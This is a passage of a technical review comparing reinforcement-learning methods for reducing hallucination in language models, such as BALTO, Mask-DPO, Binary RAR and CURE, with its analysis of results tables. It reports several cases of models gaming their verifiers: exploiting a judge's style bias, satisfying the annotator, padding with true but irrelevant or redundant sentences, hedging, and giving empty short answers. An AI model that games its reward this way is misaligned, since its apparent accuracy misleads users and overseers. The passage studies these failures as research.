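| BALTO | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness and Q-Score of any training method on all three datasets, and the same was true for Qwen3-4B. On average, it beat the best competing method by 3.1 points on faithfulness and 2.7 on Q-Score, but some of the gaps are very small. The faithfulness and informativeness scores for FinLLM-Eval in this table all correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 133, which suggests a test set of about that size. If so, BALTO's lead in faithfulness over the version of GRPO that rewards the share of correct claims is a single response.

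Li and colleagues used the same verifier for training and evaluation, so a trained model could raise its scores by learning which phrasings the verifier accepts. They also ran two checks that don't depend on the verifier. On ConFiQA, a program looked for the expected answer in each response, and BALTO scored 80.2%, against 74.4% for the next best method. On the other two datasets, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two responses. It usually picked BALTO's, but for Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval it picked the response from GRPO with the share-of-claims reward 57.7% of the time.

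DeepSeek's choices also raise doubts about the Q-Score. On FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-8B had a much lower Q-Score after GRPO with the 0-or-1 reward than with the share-of-claims reward (35.3 against 46.9). Yet DeepSeek chose the 0-or-1 version over BALTO 44.0% of the time, and the share-of-claims version only 37.2% of the time. One reason may be that the informativeness score counts claims without considering whether they are useful, and a model that drops a false claim can lose the point for that response.

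The untrained model's 100% is also misleading. If the untrained model answered every question twice, with some randomness, the second answer would have more claims than the first about as often as it had fewer, so its informativeness would be 50% plus half the share of ties. By that standard, BALTO's 57.9% on FinLLM-Eval may involve little or no loss of content. For Qwen3-4B, BALTO's Q-Scores on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval (53.3 and 37.3) are below the untrained model's (62.2 and 57.1). But if a second answer from the untrained model scored 55% for informativeness, its Q-Scores would be about 34 and 31.

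### Widening the penalty to the whole claim

To test this directly, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval again, this time penalising every token of each false claim. Faithfulness fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, informativeness from 57.9% to 46.8% and the Q-Score from 53.6 to 38.6. The share of responses containing an error rose from 7.5% to 17.6%.

Informativeness fell, as expected from a penalty on correct words. The fall in faithfulness is more surprising, because a whole-claim penalty always covers the error when the claim is false. But most of the tokens it covers are correct. Suppose claims are 12 tokens long, false ones contain three wrong tokens, and the verifier is as accurate as the human check suggested. Of 100 claims it rejects, 81 are false, and it correctly locates the error in 77 of those.

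| Penalty on 100 rejected claims | Tokens penalised | Wrong tokens among them | Correct tokens among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 300 | 231 | 69 |
| Whole claim | 1,200 | 243 | 957 |

In this example, the wider penalty reaches 12 more wrong tokens and 888 more correct ones. Many of the correct ones are words a true version of the claim would need. If training makes "total revenue declined by" less likely, the model has to start the sentence differently, and the new opening may lead to a different mistake.

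This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO penalises even more correct words, yet the version that rewards the share of correct claims reached 91.7% faithfulness and a Q-Score of 46.9 on the same dataset, both well above the figures for BALTO with whole-claim penalties. The difference may come from what each method rewards. GRPO raises the probability of everything in the better responses, which probably contain many of the same correct phrases. BALTO gives error-free responses an advantage of zero, so a phrase that loses probability inside a false claim can recover only through supported claims in other flawed responses. If this is right, the harm from penalising correct words depends heavily on the rest of the training method, and the 15-point loss is not a good estimate for methods that reward error-free responses.

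The wider penalty also makes the updates larger, which is another possible cause. An optimiser such as Adam would probably cancel much of the increase in this run, because every false claim got the wider penalty, but Li and colleagues report no gradient measurements to confirm this.

Some of the difference could be due to chance. With 133 test questions, and treating the two sets of responses as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a loss of 18 for faithfulness, and from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 23 for informativeness. Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than these intervals imply. However, the intervals leave out variation between training runs, and Li and colleagues report only one score for each setting.

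No independent judge assessed the whole-claim run either. The precise penalty falls only on the words the verifier flags, so it may train a model to satisfy that verifier better than the whole-claim penalty does. Part of the 10-point difference in faithfulness could come from this rather than from fewer false statements. Having DeepSeek or people compare the two runs would help settle this.

### Changing the compensation

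Li and colleagues also varied the positive advantage that BALTO gives to faithful tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval:

| Advantage of each faithful token | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| Half the balanced amount | 87.5% | 43.4% | 38.0 |
| Balanced (N⁻ ÷ N⁺) | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| Twice the balanced amount | 90.2% | 54.1% | 48.8 |
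| Fixed at 0.3 | 40.6% | 62.4% | 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |

Without compensation, the model became less informative than it did under the whole-claim penalty. The fixed rewards made the model more informative, because they far outweigh the penalty in a mostly accurate response. With a fixed reward of 1, the model learned to make many more claims, and about half of its responses contained an error.

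Removing the compensation lowered the Q-Score on the other datasets too, from 93.8 to 84.2 on ConFiQA and from 70.0 to 55.0 on RAGTruth. The evidence for compensation is therefore broader than the evidence for the precise penalty, which Li and colleagues tested only on FinLLM-Eval.

Too little compensation may also explain the damage from whole-claim penalties. A precise penalty with half the usual compensation had a Q-Score of 38.0, almost the same as the whole-claim penalty's 38.6. BALTO's formula raises the compensation when the penalty covers more tokens, so the two should have balanced in the whole-claim run. But Li and colleagues say only that this run extended the negative advantages to the entire claim. If they left the compensation at its old level, it would have offset only a quarter of the penalty in the 400-token example, and that imbalance could account for most of the loss.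 Their code may show which version they ran.

A fixed reward of 0.3 is closer to the balanced amount than a fixed reward of 1, but it led to lower faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval and much lower faithfulness on RAGTruth (56.0% against 72.2%). On ConFiQA, 0.3 did better. There is no obvious reason for this pattern. Scores may vary a good deal from one training run to the next, which is a reason for caution about all these comparisons.

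### Missed errors and mislabelled words

In two further runs with the same model and dataset, Li and colleagues corrupted the labels. In one, they removed the penalty from a random 20% of the wrong tokens, and the Q-Score fell from 53.6 to 48.7. In the other, they labelled a random 20% of the faithful tokens as wrong, and the score fell to 33.2. They conclude that mislabelling faithful tokens does more harm than missing wrong ones.

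The conclusion holds for both runs, but the second run corrupted far more text. The table applies each change to the 400-token example, with illustrative token counts and measured scores.

| Run | Wrong tokens penalised | Correct tokens penalised | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise penalty | 3 | 0 | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 2.4 | 0 | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
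| Whole-claim penalty | 3 | 9 | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| 20% of faithful tokens mislabelled | 3 | 21.6 | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Scores fall as the penalty covers more correct tokens, which suggests that penalising correct words is harmful. But mislabelling also makes the updates larger. In this example, it raises the total absolute weight from 6 to about 49, so the larger updates could also explain the lower scores, as in the whole-claim test.

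A fairer comparison would look at the cost per token. Li and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their figures allow a rough version. In their pilot study, wrong tokens made up 2.77% of an average response, so missing a fifth of them affects about 0.55% of the text. Let *F* be the percentage of the response that consists of faithful tokens. Mislabelling a fifth of those affects 0.2 × *F* per cent of the text. The loss of Q-Score for each 1% of the response affected is then

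*missed wrong tokens: 4.9 ÷ (0.2 × 2.77) ≈ 8.8 points*

*mislabelled faithful tokens: 20.4 ÷ (0.2 × F) = 102 ÷ F points*

Missing a wrong token and mislabelling a faithful one do equal harm when *F*, the share of the response's tokens that are faithful, is about 11.5%. Above that, missing a wrong token does more harm. Li and colleagues don't report *F*, but it is very likely to be above 11.5% in answers that consist largely of financial facts. Missing a wrong token does about 2.3 times as much harm at 27%, the share in the 400-token example, and about 4.3 times as much at 50%.

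The 2.77% describes the model before training. As training makes wrong tokens rarer, the break-even point falls. If wrong tokens averaged 1% of the response over the whole run, the break-even point would be about 4%.

The 4.9-point loss from missed tokens is the least reliable number in this calculation, because with about 133 test questions, a loss of that size could easily be partly chance. If the true loss were 2 points, the break-even point would rise to about 28%, and it would no longer be clear which kind of mistake does more damage per token. The calculation also assumes that damage grows in proportion to the number of corrupted tokens.

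But the missed-token run probably simulated milder mistakes than a real verifier makes. Li and colleagues removed labels from individual tokens at random. If "11.4%" takes five tokens, the chance that all five went unpenalised is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so training would almost always have discouraged at least part of the figure. A real verifier that misses the error leaves all five tokens unpenalised, and may even reward them if it marks the whole claim correct. A test that removed the labels from whole erroneous spans would better show how much harm a missed error does.

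The mislabelling was also unrealistic because it affected single tokens scattered across the response, whereas a verifier that wrongly rejects a claim usually marks a complete name or figure. Real false alarms may recur for the same kind of statement, such as rounded numbers, so training would repeatedly discourage such statements, while random noise is more likely to average out.

### Rewards for responses, sentences and statements

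RLFH, the method in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, provides a coarser-grained comparison. The model being trained verifies its own responses. It splits each response into sentences and each sentence into single-fact statements, then checks every statement against Wikipedia passages. It also rates how useful each statement is for answering the question, from 1 to 5.

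The reward for a statement's truth depends on both judgments. For Qwen2.5-7B, a correct statement starts at +0.45, one that the passages neither support nor contradict at −1.0, and a wrong one at −1.7. RLFH multiplies this value by a weight for usefulness, which is 1.25 if the statement answers the question and 0.1 if it is a minor extra. A wrong answer therefore gets about −2.1, and a wrong minor detail only −0.17. Each sentence also gets a reward for useful content, so that the model doesn't avoid errors by giving very short answers. This reward grows more slowly with each extra fact, so padding a sentence gains little.

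The statements are often reworded, so RLFH can't rely on an exact text search to find them in the response. One sentence in its prompts begins "It was possibly founded in 1923", and the extracted statement is "Arthur's Magazine was possibly founded in 1923." RLFH aligns the two using their longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that both contain in the same order, with or without gaps. Here this picks out "was possibly founded in 1923". RLFH then places the whole truthfulness reward on the token where the matched text ends.

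For the claim "Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", RLFH would put the reward on "2024", after the error. RLFH trains with Proximal Policy Optimization, which passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens. With RLFH's setting of 0.95, and assuming no further discount, a token ten places earlier gets about 60% of the reward's weight and one twenty places earlier gets about 36%, before the adjustment for the score that the second network predicted. The penalty therefore covers the whole statement and usually some of the text before it. Even in its finest-grained form, RLFH does not separate the wrong figure from the correct words around it.

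*On-Policy Self-Alignment* compares three versions that differ in how finely they assign rewards. One puts a single combined reward on the whole response, another puts a reward at the end of each sentence, and the third puts a reward on each statement. The score is FactScore, the share of a response's statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over three sets of questions. One set, Biography, asks for accounts of people's lives.

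| Unit of reward | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Qwen2.5-7B, Biography questions answered | Llama-3.1-8B, average score | Llama-3.1-8B, Biography questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 73.1% | 0.639 | 84.1% |
| Response | 0.651 | 65.4% | 0.647 | 87.9% |
| Sentence | 0.655 | 63.7% | 0.669 | 92.3% |
| Statement | 0.668 | 59.3% | 0.686 | 79.1% |

Finer rewards raised the average score for both models, but not the score on every set of questions. On SQuADv2, a set of reading questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher with sentence rewards than with statement rewards (0.789 against 0.786).

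For Qwen2.5-7B, some of the improvement came with more refusals. It answered 59.3% of the Biography questions with statement rewards, compared with 65.4% with response rewards. Its answers were also shorter, with an average of 17.5 correct facts instead of 20.2, and 15.5 false ones instead of 20.0. A refusal adds no statements to the average, so a model can raise its FactScore by declining questions about people it knows little about. That may be sensible, but it doesn't make the model more accurate on the questions it still answers.

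Llama-3.1-8B gave more correct facts as the rewards became finer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the average rose from 3.6 with response rewards to 5.3 with sentence rewards and 6.2 with statement rewards. This is closer to BALTO's result, where the narrower penalty produced more informative responses. The results for the two models show that finer feedback doesn't reliably increase or decrease how much information a model gives.

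RLFH's evaluation improves on BALTO's in one way, by using a separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge the final answers. But changing the unit of reward also changed how many rewards a response received and where they fell, so the comparison supports finer feedback in general without showing how much of the benefit came from not penalising correct text.

### Ignoring the correct sentences in a rejected answer

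*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to DPO. Ordinary DPO makes the preferred answer in each training pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. It therefore penalises any true sentences in the rejected answer and rewards any false ones in the preferred answer.

Mask-DPO leaves both of these groups out of the calculation. Training increases the difference

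*sum over correct sentences in the preferred answer − sum over wrong sentences in the rejected answer*

where each term is the logarithm of the sentence's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the frozen copy. This is the sentence-level equivalent of giving tokens an advantage of zero. Correct words inside a wrong sentence still lose probability, as they do under a whole-claim penalty.

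To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a model trained to spot hallucinations, labelled every sentence. For each question, the answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the preferred one and the answer with the lowest share became the rejected one. They then trained Llama on these pairs and tested it on 177 questions about other topics.

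| Training | Correct sentences | Wrong sentences | Share correct, by ANAH-v2 | Share correct, by FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Ordinary DPO reduced the number of wrong sentences by more than half, but also slightly reduced the number of correct ones. Mask-DPO removed more wrong sentences than ordinary DPO did and increased the number of correct ones by about a fifth. As in the BALTO experiment, not penalising correct text improved accuracy and preserved more content.

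ANAH-v2 chose the training pairs and also scored the results in the first three columns. Masking added 9.1 points by ANAH-v2's scores, but only 2.1 by FactScore, which wasn't used in training. The two measures use different scales, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the rest of the larger one is false. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to satisfy the annotator, since the same one was used for training and scoring. Under FactScore, the number of correct facts per answer barely changed, from 5.7 with DPO to 5.9 with masking.

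Mask-DPO also raised the FactScore on biographies from 30.3% to 39.4% without training on them. But correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, while false ones fell from 31.6 to 15.2. Gu and colleagues don't report the same test for ordinary DPO, so these results can't show whether masking helped or hurt.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence about penalties is that it used both masks together. Only the mask on the rejected answer protects correct text from a penalty. The mask on the preferred answer stops training from rewarding false sentences, and it may account for much of the improvement. When Gu and colleagues took the best of 32 answers from the untrained model to each test question, only 76.3% of the sentences were correct. If the training questions were similar, nearly a quarter of the sentences in the preferred answers were false, and ordinary DPO would have made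 those sentences more likely. Testing each mask separately would show how much each contributed.

Gu and colleagues expected labels for clauses or phrases to work better than labels for sentences, but said that suitable annotators were lacking. Another comparison in their work suggests that the quality of the labels matters more than how fine they are. SePO, a method that uses a separate model to score individual tokens, reached 58.5% when scored by ANAH-v2, ten points below ordinary DPO. Gu and colleagues suspect that the token-scoring model did badly because it had not been trained for their task.

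## Whether the model corrects the fact, leaves it out or invents another

A penalty makes some words less likely, so others must become more likely. If a model is penalised for wrongly writing that revenue fell by 11.4%, it may instead give the right figure, leave revenue out, or give another wrong figure. The outcome depends on which words the trainer penalises and on what else the model was likely to write at that point.

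### One sentence under two penalties

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token gets an advantage of −1, the logits at that position change as follows, where η is the step size:

*penalised token: falls by η × (1 − its probability)*

*any other token: rises by η × its own probability*

When training penalises a false fact, the alternatives that were already most likely gain the most probability, whether or not they are true. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds the same pattern in reasoning tasks, where penalties move probability from wrong steps to other steps that were already likely.

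Suppose revenue fell by 9.8% and the model has just written "Total revenue declined by". For simplicity, treat each figure as one token and set η to 1, which is far larger than a real training step. The table shows the effect of penalising the false figure "11.4%" in two cases. In the first, the accounts are in the prompt, so the model already gives the right figure a good chance. In the second, the model writes from memory and is mostly guessing.

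| Next token | With accounts, before | With accounts, after | From memory, before | From memory, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% (wrong, penalised) | 50% | 30.1% | 50% | 32.6% |
| 9.8% (right) | 40% | 59.3% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 12.1% (wrong) | 7% | 7.5% | 30% | 43.6% |
| 7.2% (wrong) | 3% | 3.1% | 10% | 11.9% |

With the accounts, the right figure becomes the most likely one. From memory, the model's new favourite is a different wrong figure.

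A whole-claim penalty has the same effect on the figure, but it also makes the model less likely to begin the sentence. Suppose the model starts with "Total" 60% of the time and otherwise writes about something else, and that the words from "revenue" to "by" then follow almost automatically. Penalising "Total" lowers its probability to 40.3%. Multiplying the two steps gives the chance of each outcome:

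| Outcome | With accounts: no penalty | Precise | Whole claim | From memory: no penalty | Precise | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right figure | 24% | 35.6% | 23.9% | 6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Wrong figure | 36% | 24.4% | 16.4% | 54% | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| No revenue claim | 40% | 40% | 59.7% | 40% | 40% | 59.7% |

The whole-claim penalty removes more wrong figures than the precise penalty, both when the model has the accounts and when it works from memory, but only because the model mentions revenue less often. When it does mention revenue, the figure is just as likely to be wrong as under the precise penalty. With the accounts available, the model therefore makes a third fewer correct claims than it would under the precise penalty. From memory, it has few correct claims to lose, and the precise penalty has almost no effect.

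### Repeated penalties

A single update exaggerates the problem, because the trainer will penalise "12.1%" too when the model writes it. Averaged over many samples, the first change in each logit is

*right figure: rises by η × P(right) × P(wrong)*

*each wrong figure: falls by η × its own probability × P(right)*

where P(right) and P(wrong) are the total probabilities of right and wrong continuations. So precise penalties do lead to the right figure eventually, but the speed depends on how likely it was at the start. In the example, the first push on "9.8%" is 0.24 with the accounts and 0.09 from memory. If the model never produces an acceptable continuation, P(right) is zero and so is the average change. The penalties then just chase the model from one wrong figure to another.

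"Right" here means anything the verifier accepts. A model that doesn't know the figure could write "declined by a modest amount", and training would make that phrase more likely too.

Training also has to work for companies the model hasn't seen. If the accounts are always in the prompt, the model can learn a general habit, such as checking the year before copying a figure. If it has to answer from memory, learning one company's revenue doesn't help it state another's, so it makes more sense to train the model on when to give a figure at all.

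Once the model writes "by" in the revenue claim, it has to give a figure. Penalising "by" as well as the figure would favour "Total revenue declined in 2024", which is true but less detailed.

Experiments support only parts of this argument. The logit rule follows from how models compute probabilities, and the work on negative reinforcement supports it in reasoning tasks. On ConFiQA, training with BALTO produced the expected answer more often than the other training methods did, which fits the idea that precise penalties lead to correction when the answer is in the document. The idea that they lead to new inventions when the model has no answer is an inference.

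In BALTO's own test, the whole-claim penalty produced more responses with errors, whereas the example predicts fewer wrong figures. The example may be too simple because it treats "no revenue claim" as harmless. A real model writes something else in its place, and that may also be false.

A direct test would compare each false claim the model made before training with what it writes on the same point afterwards, and count how many claims it corrected, dropped, made vaguer or replaced with another falsehood. BALTO's two scores can't distinguish these outcomes.

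### When penalties lower the probability of right answers

The logit rule covers one position at a time, but a real network uses the same parameters for every token. A penalty on one response can therefore make similar text less likely in a correct response. Deng and colleagues measured this effect in maths experiments and call it "lazy likelihood displacement".

For some problems, though, the right answers gained less probability when Deng and colleagues removed the penalties. They suggest that penalties can shift probability towards answers the model is already confident in, much as the penalty on "11.4%" helped "9.8%" when the accounts were available.

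*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* adds that wrong responses do more harm if the model gave them a low probability. The logit rule suggests why. Penalising a token with a probability of 5% lowers its logit by 0.95 × η, compared with only 0.05 × η for a token at 95%. Penalising an unusual mistake therefore causes a much larger update than penalising a habitual phrase.

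As a remedy, Deng and colleagues propose NTHR, which weakens the penalty on selected tokens in wrong responses. It uses the correct responses in a group as anchors and selects the tokens that would harm those responses most if penalised in full. Many of these tokens match key reasoning steps in the correct responses. NTHR consistently beat ordinary GRPO on maths benchmarks with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

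*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also favours adjusting individual tokens in wrong responses. Tokens in correct responses can contribute to the displacement too, but suppressing them would remove the boost they give to right answers.

NTHR and BALTO both avoid penalising useful text inside a flawed response. NTHR doesn't need a verifier to quote the error, but it needs at least one correct response in the group.

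### The case for judging the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, get good results with about the coarsest reward possible. Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward) gives a response 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction with documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to every token. The model being trained doesn't see the documents, so it has to answer from memory.

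They tested short answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test, with instructions to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results before and after training. The figures for correct answers, and for abstentions before training, are calculated from the published rates.

| Answer | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
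|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| "I don't know" | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

Averaged over the two tests, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, almost entirely because the model abstained more often. When the instructions required a guess, accuracy hardly changed (from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA). So the model learned to decline many questions it would have got wrong, along with a few it would have got right, but it didn't learn the missing facts or forget the ones it knew.

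In long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on biographies and on WildHallucination, another set of long-form questions. It also includes AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general answer quality. The VeriScore reward is the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports.

| Training | Hallucination rate, Biography | Hallucination rate, WildHallucination | AlpacaEval win rate |
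|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0% |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| GRPO with Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |

On WildHallucination, Binary RAR was only 0.3 points better than VeriScore, so its main advantage there was that it didn't damage general quality. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, it was also clearly more accurate, with an average hallucination rate of 37.7% against 46.9%.

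The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while false claims fell from about 21 to 5. The model mostly left false claims out. If it had corrected many of them, the number of correct claims should have risen. The totals don't show whether it kept the same correct claims or replaced some of them.

Qwen3-8B's average on ten tests of general ability, including maths, coding and following instructions, rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with Binary RAR and fell to 59.6 with VeriScore. One weakness of this comparison is that Chen and colleagues stopped training if the model lost more than 10% on any of these tests, which helps keep the scores stable. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule either didn't apply to it or didn't stop training in time.

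### Verifier noise

Chen and colleagues argue that a binary reward is less sensitive to verifier noise than a continuous one and harder to exploit. A continuous score can change when a model rephrases a sentence or the verifier splits it into claims differently, and GRPO turns even small differences into advantages. Binary RAR gives no partial credit, so a change of style doesn't raise the reward unless it removes a contradiction. Irrelevant documents are also unlikely to contradict any response, in which case every response in the group would receive 1 and the group would provide no training signal rather than a misleading one.

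Their tests of other rewards support the point about exploitation. VeriScore was still sensitive to style after they turned it into a yes-or-no reward with a cutoff of 0.5. When they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model produced true but less relevant statements. When they used a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. So a yes-or-no reward isn't enough on its own, and the reward also has to be based on the response as a whole.

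However, a false alarm takes away much more of the reward when the reward is binary. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects each true claim with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. An error-free response with 20 claims would lose its entire reward 64% of the time, compared with 23% for one with five claims. This noise alone would favour shorter answers. Binary RAR's verifier reads the whole response at once, so its mistakes may not add up this way, but a longer response still gives it more chances to make a mistake.

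Binary RAR also misses some inventions because it looks only for contradictions. If no retrieved document mentions an invented lawsuit, Binary RAR may reward the response that contains it, whereas BALTO would penalise the invention as unsupported. The evaluation counts unsupported claims as false, so the lower hallucination rates show a net benefit despite these misses.

### Why Binary RAR and BALTO seem to disagree

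Li and colleagues, who developed BALTO, argue that penalising whole responses suppresses correct content, yet models trained with Binary RAR, which does this, kept nearly all of their correct claims. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. BALTO's models receive the evidence in the prompt, so they can often correct a mistake. Binary RAR's models have to rely on memory, so leaving the fact out is often the best they can do.

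The amount of error in flawed responses also varies widely. Before training, about 70% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were false, so a penalty on a whole biography fell mainly on false claims. In BALTO's pilot study, less than 3% of the average response was wrong. A wrong short answer contains little correct text to protect, apart from any reasoning that comes before it.

Binary RAR also depends on its KL term, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of this penalty. In theory, the best policy under such an objective is

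*new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)*

All acceptable responses have the same reward, so they keep their original proportions relative to each other while wrong ones become less likely. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 70% and with "I don't know" 10%. With a very small β, the wrong answers almost vanish, leaving about 67% correct answers and 33% abstentions. If the original model never answers the question correctly, only the abstentions remain.

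Training redistributes probability here as it does in the revenue example, but to different alternatives. When a whole response becomes less likely, "I don't know" can replace it, whereas most of the alternatives after "declined by" are other figures.

Real training only approximates this optimum. In one test with β set to 0.001, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B run and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so the right value seems to depend on the model. To compare precise and response-level penalties fairly, researchers should therefore tune the KL term separately for each.

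The two studies also measure content differently. BALTO's informativeness score counts false claims as well as true ones. Binary RAR's biographies have less than half as many claims as before, so most of them would probably score as less informative even though they contain almost as many correct facts. A count of correct claims is a better measure of lost content when many of the original claims were false.

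### Rewarding the decision to make a claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) makes deciding whether to include a claim an explicit step. In its method, CURE, the model reasons about the question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate step writes the final answer from the claims above a chosen confidence threshold.

The last stage of training uses GRPO with a fixed cost for each claim. If the output meets the requirements on format and relevance, the reward is

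*sum over claims of (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.6*

A correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be correct. Replacing a wrong figure with another wrong one leaves the reward unchanged, omitting the figure raises it by 0.6, and correcting the figure raises it by 1. The trainer applies the reward only to the words of the claims, so that the reward doesn't distort the confidence values.

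An earlier stage teaches the confidence values by direct preference optimization, pairing an output with a copy that makes the same claims but has corrected confidence. On biographies, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 64.7% in this stage and to 65.9% in the last stage, which uses the factuality reward. Most of the improvement came in the earlier stage, probably because better confidence values let the system drop more of the doubtful claims.

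The confidence values were still far from reliable. On biographies, the finished model gave a random correct claim higher confidence than a random wrong one 67.6% of the time, slightly below the original model's 69.1%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid rewarding a model for leaving out facts it can state correctly. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia and put the supported ones on a checklist. Their method, KLCF, then rewards each new answer for the share of the checklist it covers and for the accuracy of its claims.

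Suppose an answer gets six of a checklist's ten facts right, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6 ÷ 10 and its precision on the checklist is 6 ÷ 7. Omitting the contradicted fact would raise precision to 1 without changing recall, while correcting it would also raise recall to 7 ÷ 10. Omission therefore scores better than a falsehood, and correction scores best. The original model has produced every item on the checklist at least once, so correction is a realistic aim.

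### Less detail and irrelevant facts

If a reward measures only the share of claims that are true, a model can score well by making very few claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this led a model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well led a model to add facts that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

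Their remedy combines three terms. *F* is the number of correct claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and λ and μ are weights:

*reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)*

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail, but by less as the answer grows. The third discourages answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Across six sets of questions, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the number of correct facts rose by 23%, with no loss of general helpfulness.

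The benefit seems to vary by model and test. When Liu and Wang used this method as a baseline, it raised accuracy on biographies only from 45.7% to 47.1%. The gain may have been so small because it is difficult for a model to add more correct facts if it doesn't know them.

### True but empty steps

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual sentences in the reasoning that small models write before answering. When the final answer is correct, a sentence gets +1 if a checker finds that the supplied text supports it and −1 otherwise. The models learned to add sentences that were true but contributed nothing, such as restatements of an earlier point.

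The remedy is to penalise redundancy. For each sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier one. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the sentence is faithful, its reward falls by 0.2, and by a further 0.2 each time the model returns to the same earlier sentence. This penalty alone can't reduce a faithful sentence's reward below zero. A second penalty covers repeated strings of words.

When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, Nie and colleagues also keep the text before it and resample the rest. If the original response gets a reward of −1 and the new one +1, the shared opening has an average reward of 0, while the original continuation is penalised and the new one rewarded. For the revenue claim, this could give training an example of a correct sentence, instead of leaving the probability taken from the false one to spread over the alternatives.

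The table shows the results of removing each part from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Faithfulness is the share of final answers that the supplied text supports, and accuracy measures agreement with the expected answers.

| Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| Without the repetition penalty | 74.1% | 54.7% |
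| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3% |

Resampling mattered most. The questions came with the relevant text, so the model had a good chance of finding a correct continuation. When a model answers from memory, the second attempt might just be another guess.

### Vague wording

A model can also avoid errors by being less definite. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses this in image captions, where phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" are hard to prove wrong. A judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and counts hedging as an error when the image is clear. The trainer reduces the reward further if the caption contains more hedging phrases than the limit for its length.

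Without this extra penalty, hedging phrases were about twice as frequent (1.75 per 100 words against 0.89). The captions also had slightly more false details (an average of 1.60 per caption against 1.52) and slightly fewer missing facts (0.76 against 0.80). So the penalty made the captions more definite without clearly making them less accurate.

*ClaimDiff-RL* also shows how the severity of penalties affects omission. The judge sorts errors into three levels, and the trainer can give the more serious levels more weight:

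| Weights for the three levels | False details per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
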